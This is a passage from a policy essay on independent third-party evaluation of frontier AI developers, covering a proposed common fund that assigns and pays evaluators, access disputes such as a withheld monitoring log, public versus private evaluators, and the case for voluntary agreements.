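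Developers are also trying to influence which evaluation findings would lead to government action. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Illinois uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Anthropic's bill would, if passed, reinforce the focus on catastrophic risks that Kalkar and colleagues criticise.

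Developers can use a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that the code specifies situations in which developers need an independent assessment. This requirement limits a developer's freedom to do without one, but it is weaker than a right for the assessor to see particular evidence.

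Another European law, the Digital Services Act, has a useful model for access. Researchers who want data from a large online platform must show that their request is necessary and proportionate. The platform may ask for changes or offer different data that would answer the same question. Kalkar and colleagues include a similar procedure in their proposal for AI.

### A common fund that assigns evaluators

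None of the state laws stops a developer from choosing its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose taking that choice away from developers through a voluntary fund. AI companies would each contribute about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period. The companies could start the fund quickly through their existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

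Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their proposal works in six steps:

1. Lawmakers decide which kinds of AI system need an independent evaluation. Companies pay a fee into the fund in advance, based on how much work their systems are likely to require.
2. An oversight body approves IVOs for particular kinds of work. An organisation with approval to assess AI tutors in schools could not automatically assess hacking ability.
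3. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan. It states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
4. A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary skill or security, then compares the cost of the rest. It may also rotate work among qualified bidders. The company can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
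5. The IVO carries out its plan and keeps its planned tests separate from any exploratory ones in its report. The company can respond, and a second panel of experts reviews technical disputes.
6. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work. Payment does not depend on how many problems it finds.

The oversight body would also re-examine some evaluations, including a random selection. The package therefore resembles the Gujarat reform, which combined assignment, central payment and back-checks. An evaluator's next job would depend on its record with a committee that gains nothing from a clean report, rather than on pleasing a developer.

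Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Under this rule, Accenture would have to give up its consulting work for Anthropic before it could evaluate Claude, and it might well prefer to keep that work.

The compulsory fee matters because even a well-protected fund can depend on its donor. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust it can't revoke. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but the board needs further payments from Meta to continue after that. Kalkar and colleagues therefore prefer the model of the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects fees that companies must pay by law.

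The largest developers should be able to afford the cost. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation capacity alongside Accenture is several times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask it to pay. Smaller companies may find a fee harder to afford, so Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale. States also have a way to collect the money. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its Act. It could extend this charge to pay for audits and then choose the auditors itself.

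Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If five developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took ten people ten weeks, the work would take 1,000 person-weeks a year, or about 22 full-time evaluators working 45 weeks each. If conflict rules excluded 30 percent of evaluators from each assessment, the system would need about 32. That seems achievable, but there would be few spare evaluators if several assessments had to happen at once.

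A committee with only two qualified bidders would have little choice, and rotation would soon bring the same team back. Kalkar and colleagues suggest training programmes, professional certificates and teams drawn from several organisations. Certificates would help only if people could earn them without first working at a developer, because otherwise certification would make the existing recruitment pattern permanent.

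The proposal could also leave the public knowing less about each evaluation than it does now. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, and a regulator or court would receive them if it needed to act on them. Everyone else would get a short statement of the scope, overall result and limitations, along with anonymous data from many evaluations. Transluce and Apollo plan more detailed public reports under their agreements with OpenAI. A law could set up the fund and also require its evaluators to publish their evidence, with narrow exceptions for secrets.

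### When a developer refuses to hand over a log

Suppose an evaluator is checking whether a developer properly monitors its internal AI agents. The evaluator asks for a 30-day log of every time somebody paused or changed the monitor. The developer refuses, saying the log would reveal trade secrets.

Under a voluntary agreement like Transluce's with OpenAI, the developer decides whether to provide a log the evaluator requests. If it refuses, the evaluator can publish the request and the refusal, and can complain to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee supports the company, the evaluator must finish without the log and decide how strongly to criticise its absence while hoping to be invited to do the next assessment.

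Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would have listed the log in its plan, and the oversight body would already have judged the request proportionate. The developer would have to offer an alternative, perhaps the records for five random days. If the monitor had been off for two of the 30 days, that sample would miss both 69 percent of the time. The evaluator could therefore explain why it needed the whole log.

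An arbitrator would then make a final, legally binding decision, which might let the evaluator read the full log in a secure room at the company without keeping a copy. The oversight body, or a contractor it trusts, would have checked the evaluator's security beforehand, so the company could not use its own vetting to exclude a critic. An evaluator that leaked the log could lose its approval and face legal action.

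The developer might still refuse, or might never have kept the log. The evaluator could then report "insufficient evidence" about the monitor, which Kalkar and colleagues treat as a valid result. The evaluator would not have to guess, and missing evidence would not count as a pass.

But a finding of "insufficient evidence" would deter refusals only if it had consequences. Kalkar and colleagues want regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what an evaluator's findings mean. Suppose a regulator would delay a release by eight weeks if the log showed a serious failure, and the developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does. The developer would then expect an average delay of 4.8 weeks if it handed over the log. If "insufficient evidence" led to a delay of only two weeks, the developer would be better off withholding the log. A developer that knew the log was damning would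 withhold it unless refusing delayed the release by at least eight weeks.

The payment rules would also need to stop a developer from delaying an evaluator's income. Kalkar and colleagues give the end of data collection as an example of a stage that triggers payment, and a refusal could keep the evaluator from completing that stage. The fund could treat a well-documented refusal as completing it.

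Compulsory access might make developers less candid. A company that knows an evaluator can demand its records may write fewer of them, send every question through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shared unpublished information by choice, and METR might not have known to ask for some of it.

This objection is strongest for unexpected problems, which an evaluator often learns about from a helpful employee. It is weaker for records that every developer should keep, such as changes to a safety monitor. Gujarat's inspectors could measure the pollution themselves, so they did not need plants to be candid. A law could similarly set a minimum standard for records and give evaluators direct access to models, while leaving companies free to share more. Protecting employees who speak to an evaluator would also help, but would require a broader list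 than the one in the Illinois Act.

### Public and private evaluators

Governments could avoid many of these problems by using tax money to test models themselves. Lawmakers could also give a public evaluator powers they might hesitate to give a private organisation, such as the right to inspect a developer's computers. Staff with security clearance could study biological or military risks that a private evaluator may not be able to examine safely.

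The main practical difficulty is pay. METR already struggles to compete with developers' salaries, and a public body could struggle more because of government pay limits. Its best testers might leave for the companies they had been testing, and those who stayed might fall behind technically.

Political pressure could also replace commercial pressure. A government might fear that a harsh finding about a local developer would help a foreign competitor, or it might use evaluations to punish a company whose managers had criticised it. Both pressures are structural because replacing the evaluator's staff would not remove them.

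Kalkar and colleagues would therefore keep testing separate from oversight. Private IVOs would run the tests, and the body that approves IVOs would not run any. That body could be a government agency or an independent nonprofit, like the one that accredits American engineering degrees. A nonprofit might avoid pay limits and sudden policy changes, but it would still need a law to make its decisions binding. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and that they don't yet have a good way to manage them.

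Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm pays for the review, but the regulator can choose the expert itself instead of leaving the choice to the firm. An AI regulator with the same power could investigate a particular incident without employing a large permanent testing team.

Public and private evaluators could also check each other. A government institute might repeat a random sample of private evaluations, and private evaluators might occasionally repeat the institute's. Officials could still ignore a dangerous result for political reasons, but this would be harder to hide if a private evaluator had independently found the same problem.

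### The case for voluntary agreements

Some opponents of compulsory rules think the science is not ready. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. The Chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust.

The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its argument has some merit. Kalkar and colleagues support compulsory evaluation but acknowledge that the field lacks established ways to certify evaluators or validate their methods. If a legislature required a particular test now, developers might still be training their models to pass it long after researchers had found a better one. An official certificate could also make a weak test look more reliable than it is.

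Voluntary agreements are easier to change than laws. OpenAI has given four organisations different assignments, and the results may show which kinds of access are most useful. Evaluators can also try a method with one company before a government requires it of all developers. A developer may agree to an experiment that it would challenge in court if the law required it.

However, the uncertainty about methods affects some parts of a law much more than others. A legislature needs reliable tests before it can ban models that fail them, but even without such tests it can stop evaluators from negotiating jobs with the company under review, pay them from a common fund, or let them see a monitoring log. Such access may even help researchers develop better tests. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest phasing in requirements, starting with the skills and management practices that an oversight body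 can already check.

A legislature could therefore require access and independent payment first and decide on pass marks later. Until then, evaluators would publish what they found and what they could not determine.

Waiting for better methods risks nobody returning to the question. The SEC, for instance, never introduced the assignment system for credit ratings that Congress had left to its judgment. Illinois avoided this risk by putting the start date for its audits in the Act. A law on assignment could similarly let voluntary agreements continue for two years, then start the compulsory system automatically unless the legislature votes to change it.
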